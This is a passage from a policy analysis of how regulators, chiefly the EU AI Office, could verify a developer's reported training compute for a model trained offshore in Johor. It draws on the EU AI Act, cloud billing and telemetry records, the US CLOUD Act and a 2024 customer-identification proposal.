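A government can also base the duty on the operator's nationality, as BIS proposed for large clusters. This would cover training runs by foreign developers abroad. The best evidence on how far such a duty would extend is Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 data center projects outside the United States.

They first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centers or supercomputers. They then followed the results to news reports, government announcements and industry sources, and reviewed every entry by hand. The collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and covered projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there.

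| Operator | All projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Their share of the value is uncertain because a large portion has no identified operator. It would be 48% if US companies operated none of those projects and 84% if they operated all of them. Among projects with a known operator, US companies account for about 75% of the value, according to Richardson and colleagues. Some of the projects without an identified operator are planned sites that had not yet announced one.

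They estimate that the US government could claim some jurisdiction over 76% of the world's computing capacity, by adding the 54% that the Synergy Research Group places in the United States to 48% of the rest. But these percentages measure different things. The Synergy figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies, while the 48% is a share of investment in a sample drawn from public announcements. Investment is also a loose proxy for compute, because land costs, labor costs and bulk discounts differ between countries. The sample probably underrepresents projects in China, and a search for "sovereign" projects may favor those with government backing over an ordinary commercial site in Johor.

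The study is more useful as evidence that American operators matter abroad than as a guide to any particular training run. Chinese tenants rent most of their known overseas capacity at sites that belong largely to DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, both based in Singapore. A reporting duty on American operators would miss those sites, and much of their growth came after the study's data end. The United States and China can already order their own companies to produce some data held abroad, but the 48% figure does not measure an existing duty to report training runs.

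### The host country's objection

Host governments have reason to object to reporting duties based on the developer's nationality. The Johor data center uses Malaysian land and power under Malaysian law, and a foreign authority that receives regular reports from it may come to know more about the site than Malaysia does. Many governments want data centers at home to avoid this kind of dependence, but a local data center with a foreign operator does not fully prevent it. Richardson and colleagues note that India's data center policy and the European Commission's AI plans both present domestic facilities as a matter of national or European interest.

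The usual reply is that international law has long allowed states to regulate their own companies abroad, and that a reporting duty doesn't require sending officials across the border. This seems right for information the developer already holds, such as the model's parameter count, the number of training tokens and the developer's own compute total. Malaysia loses little if an American company tells the US government how large its model is. The reply is weaker when the home government wants the data center operator's logs or power readings, since these describe the host country's infrastructure and often other customers as well.

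Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries. It would also have to accept the same principle from other governments, because Beijing could demand reports from Chinese operators in Malaysia on the same grounds. Hosts might accept a nationality-based duty more readily if the home government sent them a copy of each report on a run in their territory. Malaysia would then learn about large runs in Johor without passing its own reporting law.

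## What the EU AI Office can demand about a model trained outside the EU

The Singapore company's duty to answer the AI Office comes from Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces. That provision covers companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". The place of training makes no difference, so a company that trained a model in Lyon and offered it only in Singapore would have no duty to the AI Office for that model.

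### What counts as placing a model on the market

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the Union, for payment or free of charge, "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the usual routes as downloads, cloud services, integration into applications, and APIs (interfaces that let a customer's software send requests to a model). A developer therefore needs no office or server in the EU to come under the Act, though some cases are less clear.

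*The company keeps the model to itself.* Recital 97, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the Singapore company used its model internally to run a translation service for German customers, the exemption would not apply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that relies on it must therefore keep its model below the threshold, but outsiders have no compute figure with which to check this. The Act probably does not apply at all to a large model used only in Singapore, because a recital helps to interpret the articles of a law but cannot extend them.

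When Europeans download a model's weights from a foreign site, the developer may have placed the model on the EU market, because the Commission counts downloads, including free ones. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services very probably has. The case is weaker for a university with nothing to sell. Some developers exclude the EU in their license terms. If a European company builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, though it may know nothing about the training. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, not for models, so a European website that merely hosts foreign weights does not take on an importer's duties.

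*A European company modifies a foreign model.* Under the guidelines, the company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Suppose a firm in Paris trains the Johor model further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of the reported 8 × 10^24 is 2.7 × 10^24, so the firm is now a provider, and the two amounts together exceed 10^25. But if the true figure for Johor is 2 × 10^25, the firm used only 15% of the original compute and is not a provider, so a false report in Singapore could burden it with duties that shouldn't apply.

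Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as a general-purpose model, so a developer cannot escape the rules by selling a smaller version. This is stricter than New York's law, which excludes distilled models, but it does not by itself make the smaller model one with systemic risk.

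### What a foreign developer must submit without being asked

The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the 10^25 FLOP threshold (European Commission, *Article 51*) and the two-week deadline for notification (European Commission, *Article 52*). The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", which for a large run can be before training begins. A developer that books 10,000 H100s for sixty days can calculate on the first day whether its run will meet the threshold. It might still argue that it is not yet a "provider", since Article 3 applies that term only to companies that place a model on the market.

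The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the condition. The developer may also argue in it that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, but only on the basis of the model's characteristics. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk, without disclosing trade secrets.

This part of the procedure produces compute evidence only from developers that admit to exceeding the threshold. The Singapore company claims 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it sends nothing. Article 53 still requires it to document its compute. Under Annex XI, that documentation must include the training time and the computational resources used for training, for example in FLOP, but not the invoices or operator's logs behind the figure.

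The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting these duties, includes a standard documentation form with fields for the training time, the amount of computation and the method used to measure or estimate it. The method is the most useful field to a verifier because it determines which records ought to exist. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not. He adds that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

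Article 53 exempts developers from keeping this documentation for models without systemic risk if they publish the weights under a free and open-source license, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption therefore depends on the training compute, which the documentation would have recorded. A developer that publishes its weights and claims 8 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to keep any documents to support that claim.

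#### The authorized representative

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release, and responds to the AI Office. This helps when a model is trained offshore, because someone in the EU whom the Office can reach then has at least one copy of the compute figure.

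But the representative has only the information the developer supplied and does not have to check whether it is true. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must stop representing the developer and inform the AI Office, so a resignation would be worth investigating. Developers of open models below the threshold are exempt from this requirement too and need no representative.

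### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, may ask a provider for its technical documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before making a request, the Office may hold a formal conversation with the provider, called a structured dialogue. It prefers to begin with less formal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

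A request for the total alone would waste the power. The total is an estimate, and under the Commission's guidelines a developer can defend an error of up to 30% as its best judgement. A chip count or an invoice is a matter of fact, and a false one is plainly incorrect. In the Johor case, the AI Office could ask for:

- the legal entity that ordered the run, the address of the data center and the name of its operator
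- the number and type of chips, the dates of the run and the number format
- the parameters, the training tokens and the average utilization, with the logs from which the developer calculated it
- the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data, and the places where that work was done
- the rental invoices, and any contract term that entitles the developer to the operator's records

The final item can lead to evidence from outside the company. If the contract entitles the developer to the operator's logs, the Office can ask the developer to obtain them, and the developer would have to explain a refusal. It may have a good reason, for instance that Malaysian law forbids the operator to release them.

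### Why testing the model does not reveal its training compute

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), it may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that this may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

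This is extensive access to a finished model, but the compute total depends on how the developer trained it. Suppose the evaluators receive the weights of the Johor model and count 100 billion parameters. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, the reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 13 trillion training tokens. If the developer actually used 33 trillion, the total was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. The weights file would be the same size in both cases. The model trained on 33 trillion tokens would probably perform better, but so would one trained on 13 trillion tokens of better text, and the evaluators cannot tell from the model's answers which explanation is right.

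The Act allows for the loose relationship between compute and capability by requiring the Commission, under Article 51, to adjust the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. Some of the total training compute leaves little trace, such as the compute used to generate synthetic samples that the developer discarded before training.

Source code can help more if it includes the training code and not just the software that runs the finished model. A configuration file might specify 8 million tokens per training step and 1.67 million steps, which gives the 13 trillion tokens. But the developer wrote that file and could have edited it or supplied one from a shorter run. The file is a training record that the Office could have requested under Article 91, and it needs the same checking as other such records.

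Access to the infrastructure that hosts a model may not give the AI Office the operator's logs from training. A developer can train a model in Johor and host it in Frankfurt, where the machines would show only how the model now serves its users. Even if training and hosting took place in the same building, the regulation grants access for evaluating the model, and a demand for last year's power readings would stretch that purpose.

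Testing gives the AI Office an alternative to relying on the compute figure. The Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, based on criteria that include the number of users and the model's access to tools. It then does not have to prove that training exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. If the developer of a very capable model denies a large training run, this is probably quicker than a dispute about utilization in Johor. Designation on these grounds is less useful near the threshold, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is now well behind those, and the Commission might have little to rely on apart from the model's compute or a large number of users.

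### Premises, data center operators and officials abroad

When the AI Office investigates a general-purpose model, Articles 91 and 92 let it request information and access to the model. The implementing regulation adds rules on experts, hearings and files. The Office has no express power to enter premises.

The EU AI Office gained inspection powers in July 2026, but they cover only AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, and not the models inside them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, made the Office responsible for most systems that a provider builds on its own model. Officials inspecting these systems may enter business premises "located in the Union", copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

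| Power | In a case about a model | In a case about a system built on the provider's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Require information | From the provider or its representative | From the provider, and from companies in its group that use the system |
| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Yes |
| Enter premises | No express power | Yes, but only in the EU |
| Impose daily penalties | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
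| Compel a separate data center operator | No | No |

The Singapore company may sell a chatbot in Europe and have a sales office in Dublin. If the AI Office reasonably suspected a breach concerning the chatbot, it could inspect the Dublin office and examine data there "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored". Officials might come across training records that the Dublin staff can open. But the inspection would need a genuine purpose connected with the chatbot, and a court might well object if the AI Office had used it to look for a compute total.

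For offshore training, the power to order a company to keep records would be more useful than the power to enter an office, because operators delete logs. But both powers apply only to AI systems, not to models. In a case about a model, the AI Office has to request specific logs early, so that deleting them afterwards would at least look bad.

These powers don't cover data center operators unless they are also providers, as Google is. The Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorized representatives, importers and distributors, and a company that only rents out chips is none of these. The Malaysian operator in Johor could therefore ignore a request from the AI Office without breaking the Act.

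The data center operator could also choose to cooperate, but it has a reason to hesitate, because under the implementing regulation anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings accepts that the Commission may later give access to them. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts would normally see the full version, under confidentiality terms. If the operator volunteered its power readings, those lawyers would probably learn that it had helped build a case against the developer, its own customer.

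Nothing in these provisions authorizes officials to act in Malaysia, so an inspection in Johor would still need the host government's consent.

### Corrective measures, hearings and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph describes these steps as an escalation, with market restriction as the extreme case. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding. If the Singapore company turned out to have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the natural first step would be to require it to notify the Commission of the model, correct its documentation and carry out the heavier duties.

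The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Doubt about a model's compute total would rarely be enough without evidence that the model is dangerous.

Providers also have procedural rights. Article 94 gives them the general guarantees of EU product law, including the right to a hearing before an adverse decision. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider may then ask to see the Commission's file. A developer that wants to rely on documents in a non-EU language, such as Malay invoices or Chinese job logs, must pay for a faithful translation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings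 Implementing Act*, these rules took effect on August 10, 2026, and also set time limits for fines.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the main duties, giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access or failing to carry out corrective measures. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. That requirement protects a developer whose compute estimate is within the 30% margin of error, because the Commission would struggle to call an estimate negligent when its own guidelines accept it. The Singapore company does not have this defense if its true figure is 2 × 10^25.

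Some models are not yet subject to enforcement. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring them into compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's formal powers began on August 2, 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, with questions about safety, security and how the companies train their models. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), an AFP report, calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the requests dealt mostly with safety and copyright.

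Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, describes two separate sets of requests. Selected developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, while more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and the required summary of training content. If this account is right, most recipients had to explain what data they used, not how much compute. None of these reports mentions a question about training compute, although the phrase "how they train their models" could include one. The security questions also covered the protection of physical infrastructure, and the answers might incidentally reveal which data centers a developer uses.

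The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is hard to judge how developers outside the EU respond. According to Kurs' *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, though it confirmed recent contacts with both about cybersecurity. Nemko Digital notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral had not answered Euractiv's questions by publication. They may still have answered the Commission in full. It is also not public whether any developer that trains in Southeast Asia received a request.

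There is better evidence of how American companies behaved before the powers began. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it received access from August, if needed. Both cases concerned cybersecurity and access to a model, so they are weak evidence of how either company would react to a request for logs from a foreign data center.

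Staffing will limit how many such inquiries the AI Office can run. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Checking one offshore run means reading contracts, job schedules and telemetry, perhaps in several languages, and the same staff also have to evaluate frontier models.

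### How much leverage the Office has

The Office has considerable leverage over a company with large European revenue. Christoph puts 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover at more than €9 billion, and losing the European market would cost far more. Such a company usually has offices and bank accounts in the EU, so the Commission can collect a fine. If the company owns its data centers abroad, it also can't blame an outside operator for missing logs. But the Office has the most leverage over the largest developers, whose compute totals are least in doubt because they train well above 10^25 FLOP and have little to gain by denying it.

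Doubtful totals are more likely to come from smaller developers near the threshold. If the Singapore company had a worldwide turnover of €200 million, of which €10 million came from Europe, the maximum fine would be €15 million, or a year and a half of its European sales. A fine that large is a strong reason to answer honestly if the company wants to grow in Europe, but also a reason to leave if an honest answer would bring duties that cost more than the market is worth. If it left, the AI Office would have protected the European market to some extent but still wouldn't know how much compute the company used.

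The Act is hardest to enforce against a developer that publishes its model's weights and has no assets in the EU. The Act may well apply to such a developer, and the Commission can fine it, but collecting the fine would depend on a foreign court, and courts are generally unwilling to enforce another government's penalties. Recalling the model would achieve little once thousands of people have copied the weights. If the developer claims its model is below the compute threshold, it doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the Commission may have to send its letter to an address in Singapore or Hangzhou.

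The remaining option is to put pressure on the developer through its European customers. If the model's capabilities or reach justify it, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and add it to the public list of such models. Banks and manufacturers may then hesitate to build on it. That would matter to a developer that earns money from paid support or hosting in Europe, but perhaps not to one that publishes weights for prestige or to please its own government. The AI Office has authority over European companies that build on the model, but they have no records from the training run either.

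## Using cloud billing and telemetry records as evidence

A data center operator keeps records for its own purposes, such as billing customers and fixing faults, and the developer has little control over most of them. These records are therefore the best check on the developer's compute figure, if a verifier can get them. In the original Johor case, the operator is a Malaysian company. If it were instead the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, with a billing office in Singapore and engineers in Seattle monitoring the cluster remotely, the records of one training run might be in three countries.

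### What the operator records

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot show | Usual retention | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | The most compute the customer could have used | Whether the customer used the chips | Years, with the contract | Country of the office that signed the contract |
| Invoice | Who paid, for which chips and for how long | What the chips did | Years (seven under Malaysian tax law) | Billing office and parent company |
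| Chip-hours (the metering data behind the invoice) | How many chips the customer held on each day | Utilization | Months to years | Host country and central billing system |
| Job schedule | Which chips worked on one job, and when | What the job computed | Months | Host country |
| Chip activity | How busy the chips were | Which model they were training | Days or weeks in detail, longer as averages | Host country, often with a copy in a central monitoring system |
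| Power | Whether the chips were working or idle | The number of operations | Months to years | Host country |
| Network traffic | Which chips worked together, and how much data left the site | The number of operations | Days or weeks in detail, years for billed totals | Host country |

Each operator decides how long to keep its technical records, so the retention periods given here are rough expectations. Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, keeps one-minute readings for 15 days and hourly ones for about 15 months. If other operators do something similar, a verifier who requests records six months after a training run will find only hourly averages.

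Reservation records are most useful for ruling out training runs above a given size. With utilization set to 100%, the hardware formula gives the maximum compute a run on the reserved chips could use, which Heim and colleagues call a "theoretical compute budget". A customer who reserved 1,900 H100s for thirty days could not have reached 10^25 FLOP on them, even using the chips' faster 8-bit arithmetic.

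Operators bill by the chip-hour, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) concludes that operators can easily identify a customer's total FLOP. This is too optimistic, because calculating FLOP also requires the chips' utilization, which can't be determined from the Johor developer's 7.2 million chip-hours alone.

Chip-hours are still probably the first record to request, because a developer that hides a large amount of compute usually has to hide chip-hours too. If the true total in Johor was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty days of 16-bit training would have required 77% utilization, which is well above the usual range. It is more likely that the run lasted sixty days at 39% and the developer reported only half of it. The second month's invoice would expose this. (An 8-bit run could reach the same total in thirty days, and no invoice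 would reveal the number format.)

The developer might reply that it spent the second month serving users or running failed experiments, which the Commission's guidelines let it leave out. Verifiers can check that answer against the job schedule, which would show whether all 10,000 chips worked on one job or were divided among many. But large runs often stop and restart after hardware faults, so a single run can appear in the schedule as dozens of jobs.

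Readings of chip activity come closest to measuring utilization, but their labels can mislead. Nvidia's standard "GPU utilization" reading is the share of time in which the chip was doing any work at all, so it can be 100% while the chip performs a third of its peak operations. A developer who reports 31% utilization and an operator whose logs show 98% may both be right. Detailed counters of executed instructions are more accurate, but Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that collecting them with one common Nvidia profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, which makes it impractical to leave on for a month. Nvidia's data center software can instead report how often the chip's matrix units are busy, which is a reasonable substitute.

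Power readings are harder for a customer to falsify. Power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so Heim and colleagues recommend calibrating the readings for each type of machine. The meter's location also matters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind a single meter as one dominant training run on top of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, each with its own rhythm. The operator's meters on individual racks avoid much of this mixing, but the electricity supplier may have only the total.

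Network records help establish which chips belonged to the run. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) describes how an operator can match traffic to a particular workload by combining traffic data from its switches with logs from the software that passes data between chips. The operator also meters data entering and leaving the site, and sometimes bills for it.

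### What the operator sees in each kind of rental

How many of these records exist depends on what the customer rented.

| Arrangement | What the customer controls | What the operator normally sees | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed training service | The model, data and settings | All seven records, including each job | The contents of the customer's code and data |
| Rented virtual machines | The software inside each virtual machine | Chips assigned, hours, power and traffic | Jobs, and often chip activity |
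| Whole servers rented bare | Everything on the server, including the operating system | Chips assigned, hours, power and traffic | Jobs, and chip activity unless the customer shares it |
| Colocation | The machines themselves | Floor space, power and outside network connections | The number and type of chips, and what they do |

The operator can see the most when it sells a managed service, because its own software starts and stops the jobs. With virtual machines, a layer of software divides each physical server among customers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this layer hides low-level telemetry, so an operator may be unable to tell which customer used the compute or notice that the customer has switched to a different use. When the customer rents bare servers, any program that reads chip activity runs on an operating system the customer controls,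 but the operator can still rely on its own switches and power meters.

A colocation operator is more like a landlord. It can report that a customer drew 13 megawatts, which is about right for 10,000 H100s in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, but also for a smaller number of newer chips. The customer holds the other records, so if the customer is the developer, the verifier has no independent source for them.

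Confidential computing further limits what the operator can see. The chip encrypts the customer's code and data so that the operator cannot read them, even while the job is running. The operator still knows how many chips it assigned, for how long, and how much power they drew. But on an H100, turning on full protection also disables the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is processing. A verifier would then have a good count of chip-hours but a poor estimate of utilization.

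Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could in principle use the same technology to prove a property of a run, such as the compute it consumed, without revealing anything else. They also say that researchers have explored this use less than others, and that nobody has fully tested such methods in commercial data centers.

### Operators as record-keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues propose giving operators a legal role like the one banks have under anti-money-laundering law. An operator would identify any customer renting enough chips for a very large run and ask what the chips were for. It would then compare the answer with its own data, look into doubtful cases and refer inconsistencies to the regulator. To protect privacy, it might report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

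In the identity check that Egan and Heim describe, the operator would record the customer's directors, its beneficial owners and anyone to whom the customer sublets the chips. US financial rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The operator would also keep monitoring customers whose usage was approaching the threshold.

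Experience with banks suggests that such duties do little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Operators also have a commercial reason to avoid asking their largest customers awkward questions. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that operators and developers have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports when they are the same company or close partners, and they suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for those cases.

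A US law that makes American operators report on customers abroad may also conflict with foreign privacy rules. Heim and colleagues suggest a compromise between allies, in which the operator could report to the government of the country where the customer is based. In the Johor case, that government would be Singapore's, and the AI Office would learn the result only if Singapore chose to share it.

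#### Telling training from other work

An operator that doesn't see the jobs may still be able to infer what kind they were. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but they doubt it would do as well in a commercial data center, where hardware and software vary more.

Rahman and Tajdari went further by including workloads designed to deceive their classifier. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, taking nine standard readings once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, missing about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagging about 3% of other work. Accuracy was considerably lower on the hardest disguised workloads. The results are encouraging, but no test used more than eight data center chips, so they do not establish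 how well the method would work for a run on 10,000.

A false-alarm rate of 3% would be a nuisance to an operator screening thousands of customers. It matters less to a verifier who already knows which chips to ask about and can compare readings from all of them over a month. The method's greater weakness is that it depends on honest readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a renter cannot control the server's underlying operating system, but a renter of a bare-metal server can. They say the chips would need built-in protection against tampering if the operator itself wanted to deceive the verifier.

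In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measure the current in a cable with a loop-shaped probe placed around it, instead of relying on software. They used 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They say the signal can be observed without the operator's cooperation, though in Johor somebody would still have to get into the building to attach the probe.

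All these methods may become less useful as AI development changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they converge. Synthetic training data already causes a related problem. The compute used to generate it counts toward the EU total, but a model generating it does the same work as a model answering customers. Even a perfect classifier would label that work inference, so a verifier who counted only training would get too low a total.

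### The legal route through the operator's home country

If the American parent can open the Johor records from Seattle, a US authority may be able to order it to produce them without going to Malaysia. In the leading case, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant in December 2013 for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. In 2016 an appeals court agreed with Microsoft that the law behind the warrant, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, did not extend to data stored abroad.

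The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the question before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires a provider to preserve and disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it stores the data inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

American courts differ on whether "control" of a record requires a legal right to obtain it or just the practical ability to do so. A parent that wholly owns the Johor subsidiary and monitors its cluster would probably meet either standard, but a minority partner in a joint venture might meet neither. An American sales subsidiary of a Singapore operator would usually have no power to demand its parent's logs, because control runs mainly from parent to subsidiary.

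The act applies to companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public. A cloud company renting out chips fits that description, but a colocation landlord probably does not, and neither does a developer training in its own building.

The CLOUD Act extended the geographical reach of existing orders, most of which belong to criminal procedure, without creating a new kind of investigation. Investigators need a warrant to read a customer's stored files, and they generally need at least a court order based on an ongoing criminal investigation to get detailed usage logs. Understating training compute is not in itself a crime under the state AI laws, so prosecutors would have to suspect a crime such as a willful export-control violation or a false statement to federal officials.

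Foreign law can limit the order further. The United States has executive agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia that let each side's authorities send orders directly to the other's providers in cases of serious crime. The provider may ask the court to cancel the order if disclosure could break the law of a country with such an agreement and the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States. Malaysia has no such agreement, so for a record held there the provider would have to rely on the older doctrine of comity, under which an American court weighs the other country's interests but may still order disclosure.

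A civil AI regulator in the United States could use this law to a limited extent. If it has statutory power to issue subpoenas, it can obtain basic customer details, including name, length and type of service, and means of payment. These could show who rented the chips and for how long, but not how heavily the chips were used. A government agency can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while it seeks an order, and can renew the request once. This could be the most valuable step, since detailed telemetry may be deleted within weeks. Records about the operator's own site, such as its total power use, fall outside the special protection for customer data, so an ordinary subpoena may be enough to obtain them.

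The AI Office cannot issue any of these orders, and the EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation is also for criminal proceedings. But American law restricts operators from voluntarily disclosing customer usage records to American government bodies, not to foreign ones. An American operator may therefore be free, under that law, to tell the AI Office how many chip-hours the Johor run used, though its contract or Malaysian law might still forbid this. The developer's written consent would remove the contractual obstacle, so the AI Office should request it along with the developer's own records.

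To make disclosure compulsory, the EU would need to impose a new civil duty on operators that sell cloud services in Europe, and the duty would have to bind the whole corporate group. Otherwise, an Irish sales subsidiary could say that it has no control over records held by a sister company in Johor. Other governments would notice the precedent. Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse such access, and they point out that in 2022 the US government used a foreign-intelligence law to get access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

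### The American customer-identification proposal of 2024

The United States came closest to a civil reporting duty for operators in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to make foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

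A company would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of such a transaction. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness that one was highly probable, which the government could infer from willful blindness. An operator therefore could not have avoided reporting by refusing to check the size of a customer's cluster.

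The rule would have helped less with the Johor run. The executive order behind it set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, so a run of 2 × 10^25 would not have had to be reported. A Malaysian subsidiary that ran its own data center might also have been exempt, since the duties applied to US companies and resellers of their services. Companies that commented on an earlier notice had argued for excluding foreign subsidiaries.

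Industry objected to the cost of the checks, and some doubted they would work, because malicious users know how to get around identity verification. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports a warning that honest AI developers would move to non-American cloud companies. This objection is serious for offshore training, because a developer in Singapore can already choose from several such companies.

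The rule has apparently not been enacted. AGORA lists it as proposed, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the legal basis for requiring reports of training runs. The identity checks rest mainly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still finalize that part. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the chip export rule of November 2026 also relies on customer checks, but the rule does not require reports of training runs.

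### Split runs, shell companies and operators out of reach

A developer can divide a run so that no single operator sees all of it. Suppose it performs 6 × 10^24 FLOP at one site and then the same amount at another. Each operator would bill for less compute than the EU threshold, although the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues recommend that operators record a customer's rate of computing as well as the total, because a high rate indicates a very large cluster even if the customer leaves early. Network logs could then show the partly trained model moving between sites. At 16-bit precision, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, and its training state takes up several times more.

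If someone carried a partly trained model on hard drives from one operator's data center to another's, the best evidence would be in the developer's own files. Its accounts should list payments to both operators, and the training log at the second site may begin at a later step, such as 800,000, instead of zero. Egan and Heim want operators to share information about customers who spread their purchases across several operators, but they warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors and ask the government to publish guidance.

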